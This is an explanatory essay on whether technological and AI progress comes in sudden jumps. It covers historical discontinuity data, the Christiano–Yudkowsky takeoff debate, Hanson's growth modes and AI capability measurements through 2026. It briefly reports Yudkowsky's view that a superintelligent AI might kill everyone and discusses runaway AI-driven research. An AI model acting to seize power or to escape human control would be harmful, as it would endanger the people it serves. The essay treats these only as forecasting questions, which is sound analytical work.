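Nuclear weapons and the 1987 superconductor, YBa₂Cu₃O₇, both depended on new physics. Nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, and AI Impacts thinks this explains the jump in explosive power better than the chain reaction does. YBa₂Cu₃O₇ belongs to a family of ceramics that surprised physicists, whose theory seemed to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin (30 degrees above absolute zero). It superconducts at more than 90 kelvin. At about the same time, the record temperature began rising faster, by 5.7 kelvin a year instead of 0.41.

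Such changes of pace often accompanied jumps. By Grace's count, the growth rate changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that someone should check. If it is correct, people who see a jump should also expect faster progress for some time afterwards.

### Why the record gives no simple base rate

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, contained at least one large robust jump. A trend that covers centuries has many chances to jump, so the average rate was much lower, at about 0.1 percent per trend per year, or 1 percent per decade. Large robust jumps made up 1.4 percent of new data points but contributed 14 percent of total progress.

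The 32 percent is much too high for a prediction that AI will jump as it reaches the human level, because that prediction concerns one short stretch of one trend. The annual rate is more relevant, but it comes from an unrepresentative sample. Researchers had about ninety suggestions from friends, readers and image searches for abrupt-looking graphs, and they chose cases where they could find data. Hsu (2015), in *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*, reports that they also offered $50 to $500 for good examples of sudden progress.

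AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* acknowledges that this skews the collection heavily towards large jumps. The group therefore offers its figures only as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. A random sample would not solve this, because there is no natural list of trends to sample from. Anyone can define another quantity that jumped, such as explosive power per kilogram divided by the size of the bomber's crew.

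The record still bears on Thorstad's starting point, because Grace found more large jumps than she had expected. A sudden jump in some measure of AI would therefore not be extraordinary. But Thorstad disputes a stronger claim, that intelligence will keep growing rapidly through many doublings. Nuclear weapons are the best precedent for such growth, because explosive power per kilogram doubled at least 21 times between 1940 and 1960. However, they drew on a source of energy that physicists could already measure, and no weapon since 1960 is known to have been much more powerful per kilogram. A single case shows that very large and rapid gains are possible, but gives little reason to expect them from AI.

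### Why slightly worse versions usually come first

In "Takeoff speeds", Paul Christiano argues for gradual progress and explains why large jumps should be rare where they would matter most. He says it is usually easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. If many people are trying to build it, and the worse version is almost as useful, someone will probably build the worse version first. The better version is then only a small improvement on what people already have.

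The argument depends on competition. A company that could double its profits with an obvious improvement will not usually wait ten years to make it, and if it does, a rival will make it first. Where few people are trying, easy improvements can pile up, and the first person to make a serious effort may make many of them at once. This fits the evidence from ships and pyramids fairly well. It also fits nuclear weapons if the quantity people cared about most was the cost of destruction. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoother in the quantities people care about because people search hard for improvements and there are plenty of small ones to find.

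However, there was no series of slightly worse atomic bombs. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* notes that most physicists did not think such weapons plausible until about 1939, and that the United States built them within a few years of intense spending. Competitors had no time to build intermediate versions, and a bomb with too little uranium or plutonium to explode would have been useless. Christiano's argument is therefore weaker for an idea that people discover late and that only works above a threshold.

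Christiano turns his general argument into a forecast about the world economy. As Astral Codex Ten explains, world output now doubles about every 25 years, and Christiano expects it to double within four years before it ever doubles within one. Annual growth would so rise from about 3 percent to about 19 percent for several years before it reached 100 percent. Even his "slow" takeoff would be far faster than anything in economic history, but people would have some warning.

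### The reactor that almost worked

Yudkowsky answered Christiano's essay in a conversation on 14 September 2021, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2021) published the transcript that November. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* describes Christiano as expecting investment and AI capabilities to rise continuously, and Yudkowsky as expecting a "hard takeoff".

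Christiano and Yudkowsky first disagreed about what "slow" means. Christiano had written that AI affects the world sooner in a slow takeoff, because weaker systems have large effects before superintelligence arrives. Yudkowsky found this misleading because people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect superintelligence to take longer, so they expect the large effects to come more years after 2021 than he does.

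Yudkowsky accepted that weaker versions come first but denied that they need to matter much. He said that an hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction in Chicago in 1942, there was a reactor that almost did. The Wright brothers also built prototypes, but these did not fly just slightly slower. Historians can always find predecessors afterwards, even if those had hardly any practical effect.

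The threshold for a chain reaction is sharp. If each splitting atom triggers 0.99 others on average, a reaction that starts with one atom will average 0.00004 splitting atoms after a thousand rounds. If each triggers 1.01, it will average about 21,000. Engineers can raise the average smoothly from 0.99 to 1.01, but the reaction then grows instead of dying out. Grace points out that Yudkowsky's analogy concerns this change inside a single reactor, not the jump in the power of bombs. A history of explosives therefore cannot confirm the analogy.

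The analogy works less well for AI research. Small differences add up quickly in a reactor because each round takes a tiny fraction of a second. A thousand month-long rounds of research would take 83 years. In the growth law for AI software, progress looks much the same at first whether the returns parameter r is slightly above or slightly below 1. Crossing such a threshold would cause a sudden change only if research rounds were also very short or the new AI workforce were very large.

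An almost adequate AI system is also more useful than an almost adequate reactor. If a program can do four-fifths of a programmer's work, companies can sell it and use the money to build a better one. This makes Christiano's argument stronger for ordinary AI products than for bombs. But it doesn't settle what happens with abilities that matter only once they are complete, such as running a long research project without human help.

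Yudkowsky also doubted that the economy would give much warning. He thought growth might stay at around 5 percent a year until a superintelligent AI killed everyone. He argued that people could already design a vaccine in a day, but bureaucracy caused most of the delay before anyone could use it, and better AI would face the same delays. If he is right, AI could become much more capable with little effect on GDP growth, which also makes his forecast hard to test in advance.

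The same invention may look smooth when measured in dollars and abrupt when measured in kilograms. A gradualist who tries enough measures will therefore always find a smooth trend, and an opponent will usually find a jump. The only fair test is to name the measure in advance. For this debate, it should be close to what the argument depends on, such as how much AI research machines can do without people.

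### What the record can test, and Hanson's bends

The AI Impacts collection can be used to test whether new technologies often cause sudden jumps in measured quantities. Like the history of chess programs, it cannot show what happens when the technology takes over the research, because people did all the design work in both cases. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion can therefore accept all the smooth graphs and reply that the cause of the break was missing from every one. That is fair, but it also means that no jump in the collection, however large, is evidence for a loop in which machines design better machines.

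The collection also contains little about changes in the economy's overall growth rate. To support Christiano's view, Astral Codex Ten shows British GDP rising along a smooth curve with no visible Industrial Revolution. But a smooth curve can still get steeper, and economic growth has become much faster since industrial societies replaced farming ones.

The economist Robin Hanson describes this history as a series of growth modes, long periods of roughly exponential growth separated by fairly short transitions. By his rough figures, the world economy doubled every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting and gathering, every 900 years when they farmed and every 15 years once industry had spread. (It now doubles every 25 years, but that slowdown is small compared with the earlier changes.) Growth sped up almost 300-fold with farming and another 60-fold with industry. A third change of similar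 size would cut the doubling time from 15 years to between three weeks and three months.

In Hanson's account, growth speeds up greatly at each transition and then settles into a new exponential, without becoming infinite at a finite date. Such a transition can be gradual by one standard and sudden by another. According to Astral Codex Ten, Hanson argued in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky that AI would develop gradually, as farming and industry had, with many people building on one another's inventions. The Industrial Revolution took a century or two, well under a quarter of the time the farming economy took to double. A transition that took the same share of a 15-year doubling time would last about two to three years.

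Two transitions, to farming and to industry, are far too few to give a probability for a third, and the figures for early economies are little better than guesses. Still, the transitions are evidence that a sharp, lasting rise in growth is not extraordinary, so a prediction of another one needs less support. They are much weaker evidence for Chalmers's AI++, because human intelligence stayed much the same through both.

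## Do AI measurements up to late 2026 show a break?

The two broadest measures of AI progress both show it speeding up in about 2024. By September 2026 neither showed a clear second acceleration, although AI systems were by then writing most of the code at the companies that build them. Scores on some narrower tests have jumped from almost zero to more than 50% within months, but a score with a maximum can do that while the underlying ability improves steadily.

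### METR's time horizon

METR collects tasks in programming, cybersecurity and machine learning, and times skilled people on them. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits a curve to the results:

odds of success = (h / t)^b

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and b determines how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds in half of its attempts.

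| Model | Date | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The values up to Opus 4.5 come from METR's January 2026 table. In March, METR made a correction that lowered recent values by up to 20 percent.

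From 2019 to 2025 as a whole, the time horizon doubled about every 200 days. According to the January table, it has doubled every 89 days since 2024. Yearly growth therefore rose from between three- and fourfold to about seventeenfold. This is a clear bend in the trend but not a step, because successive models reached the values in between.

How much growth sped up depends on when the fit begins. A fit that begins in 2023 gives a doubling time of 131 days, or about sevenfold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January update, puts the new pace at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Later estimates by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute give a doubling time of about four months, though the institute based its estimate on the length of tasks that models complete in 80 percent of attempts.

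The forum post also predicts that the pace will drop again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes and failures, takes up a sizable share of laboratories' computing power. A laboratory that uses 1 percent of its computing power for this can increase that share tenfold fairly easily. Once the share reaches 50 percent, it can only double before the laboratory has to buy more chips. If this explains the bend, the faster pace was a temporary effect of a new method, and there is no reason to expect the doubling time to keep shrinking.

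### Why readings above 16 hours are unreliable

To estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs a collection with enough tasks the model can't do. METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks in January. The number that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, which is still very few for the newest models.

Suppose all 31 of these tasks take a person exactly eight hours, and each doubling of a model's time horizon multiplies its odds of success by 1.5. A model with a 16-hour horizon would then solve about 19 tasks on average, one with a 32-hour horizon between 21 and 22, and one with a 64-hour horizon about 24. Luck alone typically changes the number by two or three, so a doubling of the time horizon, which takes months, would be hard to tell from a lucky run.

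Estimates of shorter horizons are also uncertain. The first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, made with the older tasks, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. At one doubling every 89 days, going from the bottom of that interval to the top would take about ten months. METR also found that its estimates changed between the two task collections mainly because of the new tasks and random noise.

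METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Mythos Preview's time horizon, listed as "at least 16 hours", could therefore be 16 hours or several times as long. METR also measures some models late and skips others. The series shows a bend in 2024, but because of these limits it can't show whether another began after the spring of 2026.

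### Could the curve be levelling off?

Some researchers doubt that the time horizon is growing exponentially. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-curve to METR's older data on 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. METR had also considered an S-curve but thought its steepest point was far in the future. Ge and colleagues' curve was steepest on 6 June 2025, which implies that growth was already slowing when they published in February 2026.

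The results differ largely because the two groups measure errors differently. METR fits the logarithm of the time horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues fit the time horizon itself. A curve that gives 220 minutes for a model measured at 200 then has a squared error of 400, while one that gives 10 minutes for a model measured at 2 has a squared error of only 64, despite being wrong by a factor of five. The S-curve therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models, whose measurements are also the least certain.

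By this standard the S-curve fits much better, with an average squared error of 27 compared with 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues admit the comparison is unfair, because METR's curve was never meant to minimise that error. They offer their curve as a plausible alternative and say it doesn't refute METR's.

Results from newer models have since contradicted it. A logistic curve is steepest at half its ceiling. GPT-5 came out two months after the curve's steepest point, with a time horizon of 214 minutes in the January table, so a curve that passes close to GPT-5 must have a ceiling below 428 minutes, or just over seven hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours the month the paper appeared. Even a 20 percent reduction would leave that time horizon well above the ceiling.

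Ge and colleagues also built a more detailed model, in which a system's time horizon is the product of base-model ability and reasoning ability. Developers improve reasoning by training a model to work through a problem before it answers, as OpenAI did with o1 in September 2024. Each ability follows its own S-curve, steepest in November 2024 for base models and in June 2026 for reasoning. The product stays close to METR's old trend of one doubling every seven months until about July 2026, then levels off. This forecast was also too low. At one doubling every seven months, GPT-5's 214 minutes would have grown to only about six and a half hours by February 2026.

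The idea behind the detailed model is more convincing than its numbers. Ge and colleagues prove that when several S-curves start one after another, their product can grow roughly exponentially until the last one levels off. Exponential growth then continues only if researchers keep finding advances as useful as reasoning. Kurzweil's chain of technologies relies on the same assumption, and a better fit to past data can't show that new advances will keep coming.

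### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's tasks became too easy just before the plateau that the detailed model predicted, so the Epoch Capabilities Index is a better test of that prediction. The best score on the index rose without a plateau, from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

The index does bend upward, however. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90 percent faster than the earlier rate of about 8. A later Epoch estimate, with data up to 1 September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the rate was about 16. The difference is small, and the higher figure compares only two models, so the index has risen in nearly a straight line since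 the bend. As explained earlier, 15 points correspond to about ten times as much effective computing power, so effective computing power is still growing roughly tenfold a year.

Chan and colleagues illustrate a runaway in which AI does all the research and each doubling of software quality takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If effective computing power had started to grow like that in September 2024, from a pace of 15 points a year, the first doubling would have taken 3.6 months and all the later ones together less than a year. The index would have risen sharply before the end of 2025. It didn't, so no runaway of that strength began in 2024. But AI was nowhere near doing all the research at the time, so this is little evidence of what will happen once it does.

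### Scores that leap

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether AI systems can find their way around unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the highest score among leading models was 0.5 percent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in early September.

The score had hardly any earlier trend to break from, although its rise looks like a step. AI Impacts would not call such a jump robust, for the same reason that it left out the Eiffel Tower. A score that can't exceed 100 percent also has to rise quickly at some point to get from one end of its range to the other. If all the tasks in a test are about equally hard, a steadily improving system will fail almost all of them for years and then solve almost all of them within a short time.

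The conditions of the test matter at least as much. The 62.7 percent comes from ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that passes information between a model and the test. ARC Prize uses the same harness for every company's model. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent with another harness, which used OpenAI's own method of managing what the model keeps in view. If we treat the scores as success rates, the odds of success rose about 330-fold between March and September, and almost 600-fold when the harness changed. Comparing the 0.5 percent with the 99.9 percent would therefore credit the models with a large gain that came from the change of harness.

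Researchers had already argued about such leaps a few years earlier. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues reported in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that some abilities were absent in small models but appeared in larger ones, and that nobody could predict this by extrapolating from the small models' results. For example, small versions of GPT-3 could hardly add three-digit numbers, but a version with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did much better. Many readers took this as evidence that gradual growth in AI models produces sudden breaks.

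In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring had created most of these jumps. They found that more than 92 percent of the claimed abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for a nearly right answer. With partial credit, performance usually improved smoothly.

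The table shows how this happens when a model must get ten digits right and is equally likely to get each one wrong.

| Chance that each digit is right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Anyone who saw only the right-hand column would think that the model had learned almost nothing until its accuracy per digit passed 70 percent.

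The reply doesn't explain every jump, because some seem to reflect real thresholds. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted text. On certain tasks, models did no better than random guessing until their prediction error fell below a threshold, even when the scoring gave partial credit.

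A jump that comes from how a test is scored may still matter in practice. Nine correct digits of a ten-digit account number are useless to someone who wants to send money. Research projects may be similar, since one undetected mistake can spoil months of work. If so, steadily improving machines could quickly go from failing at long projects to completing them. The jump would be real for anyone who needed finished projects, but it would not be evidence that machines had begun to improve themselves.

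The choice of metric can also turn small gains into exponential growth. Ge and colleagues mention a finding by Sinha and co-authors that slight improvements in single-step accuracy produce exponential growth in the length of task a model can complete. A model that makes a mistake in 1 percent of steps has an even chance of completing 69 steps without one. At an error rate of 0.5 percent, that rises to 138 steps, and at 0.1 percent, to 693. Raising accuracy per step from 99 to 99.9 percent, less than one percentage point, therefore increases the length of task tenfold.

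### How early could anyone tell?

*Jolting Technologies* (Orban, 2025) proposes looking for "jolts", periods when the acceleration of AI progress is itself increasing, so that the third derivative is positive. But steady exponential growth also meets this definition, because all its derivatives are positive. Orban acknowledges that a jolt isn't enough to make doubling times shrink. He has tested his detector only on simulated data. On the noisiest data, it found 85 percent of the jolts and raised a false alarm in 15 percent of the series without one. At those rates, if one series in ten contained a jolt, about three-fifths of the alarms would be false.

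Li and colleagues more usefully ask how much time would be left once their ideal observer could tell a runaway from steady exponential growth. This observer knows the initial pace and how strong the acceleration would be, and makes a single decision with a 5 percent error rate. The table again assumes an r of about 1.39 and an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, and its last column gives the time left until the pole.

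| Gain in efficiency from each improvement | Improvements needed | Average wait | Time left (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 9.4–10.8 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 4.4–6.9 months |
| 100% | 9 | 17.3 months | 0.9–2.8 months |
| 900% | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.1–0.6 months |

Many small improvements give an observer enough data to notice the acceleration with most of the time still left. Large improvements are easier to see individually, but if progress consists of only a few of them, the observer has to wait a long time to collect enough. If every improvement doubles efficiency, AI research is already more than ten times as fast as at the start by the time the observer can tell whether progress is accelerating.

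Outsiders who follow public measurements are probably closer to the third row than to the first. They see a new leading model every few months and know little about the small improvements that went into it. They also don't know the exact starting pace. Li and colleagues suggest, but have not proved, that an observer who had to estimate it would need about 1.6 times as many improvements.

Anyone who needs time to respond could therefore be too late if they wait for proof. Suppose every improvement doubles efficiency and a government needs twelve months to put a response in place. To have a 95 percent chance of finishing before the pole, it has to start while the doubling time is at least 5.6 months. Li and colleagues assume an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, which is already too short, though these figures are also illustrations and not forecasts.

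The limit applies to someone who sees only when improvements arrive. People inside the laboratories can also see whether humans or machines make the improvements, so they should be able to detect early a bend caused by machines.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Anthropic has published figures on how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning that Claude completes the work with only high-level human supervision. The share was under 1 percent in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make these ratings, and nobody outside the company has confirmed them.

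A rise from 1 to 26 percent is large, but its effect on the pace of research may be small. If machines did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. AI also helps with the work that people lead, so the true figure could be higher. However, Anthropic's September 2026 system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, found no sustained twofold acceleration, which is consistent with machines doing about a quarter of the research.

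This could change quickly, but two measurements are too few to show how quickly. If the share rises by another 25 percentage points in the next six months, it will reach 51 percent by February 2027, and the same calculation gives a twofold speed-up. If the odds instead multiply by 35 again, as they did in the first six months, the share will reach about 92 percent, giving a thirteenfold speed-up.

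The order of events is better evidence. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and more than 80 percent in May 2026. The bend in METR's time horizon and the Epoch index came in 2024, before AI wrote much of the code, so people must have caused most of the bend through better training methods and more computing power. As AI's share of the code grew, the Epoch index kept rising at about the same rate.

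A defender of the argument can reply that progress would have slowed without AI. If ideas are getting harder to find, keeping the line straight takes a growing research effort, and AI may have supplied part of it. This is plausible, but laboratories were also hiring people and buying chips, so the index can't show how much AI contributed. A straight line also isn't a break, even if AI helps to maintain it.

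The technology writer Ramez Naam makes the sceptical case in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026). He reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Chan and colleagues lend this some support, noting that GPT-6 Astra still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. But flat results on difficult tasks are weak evidence about the future. For example, the best score on ARC-AGI-3 was still close to zero in March 2026.

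Figures for how much work AI does can mislead in the opposite direction. Li and colleagues report that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's coding agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every day worked by a person. A day that an agent spends on code nobody uses adds as much to this figure as a day in which it makes a discovery.

Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) ran into a related problem in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*. They gave groups of commercially available coding agents a short description of a topic and told them to make useful progress. Within weeks, the agents had produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but they estimate that checking everything would take them months. A graph of draft papers would therefore show a sudden jump that would be barely visible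 in a graph of checked results. The experiment also didn't cover AI research, where a program can often test an idea by running it.

Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, describe recent AI progress as "rapid but largely steady". They think that AI has not yet made research productive enough to set off an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close. Extending METR's recent trend, they tentatively expect that by mid-2028 AI will complete research projects that take people several months.

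Pachocki and Clark can see data that outsiders can't, which gives the judgement some weight, though both work for companies that are trying to automate AI research. But the paper cites the loosely calibrated estimate by Cunningham and colleagues for its claim that the threshold is near. The two papers therefore provide only one rough estimate, which puts the laboratories below the threshold.
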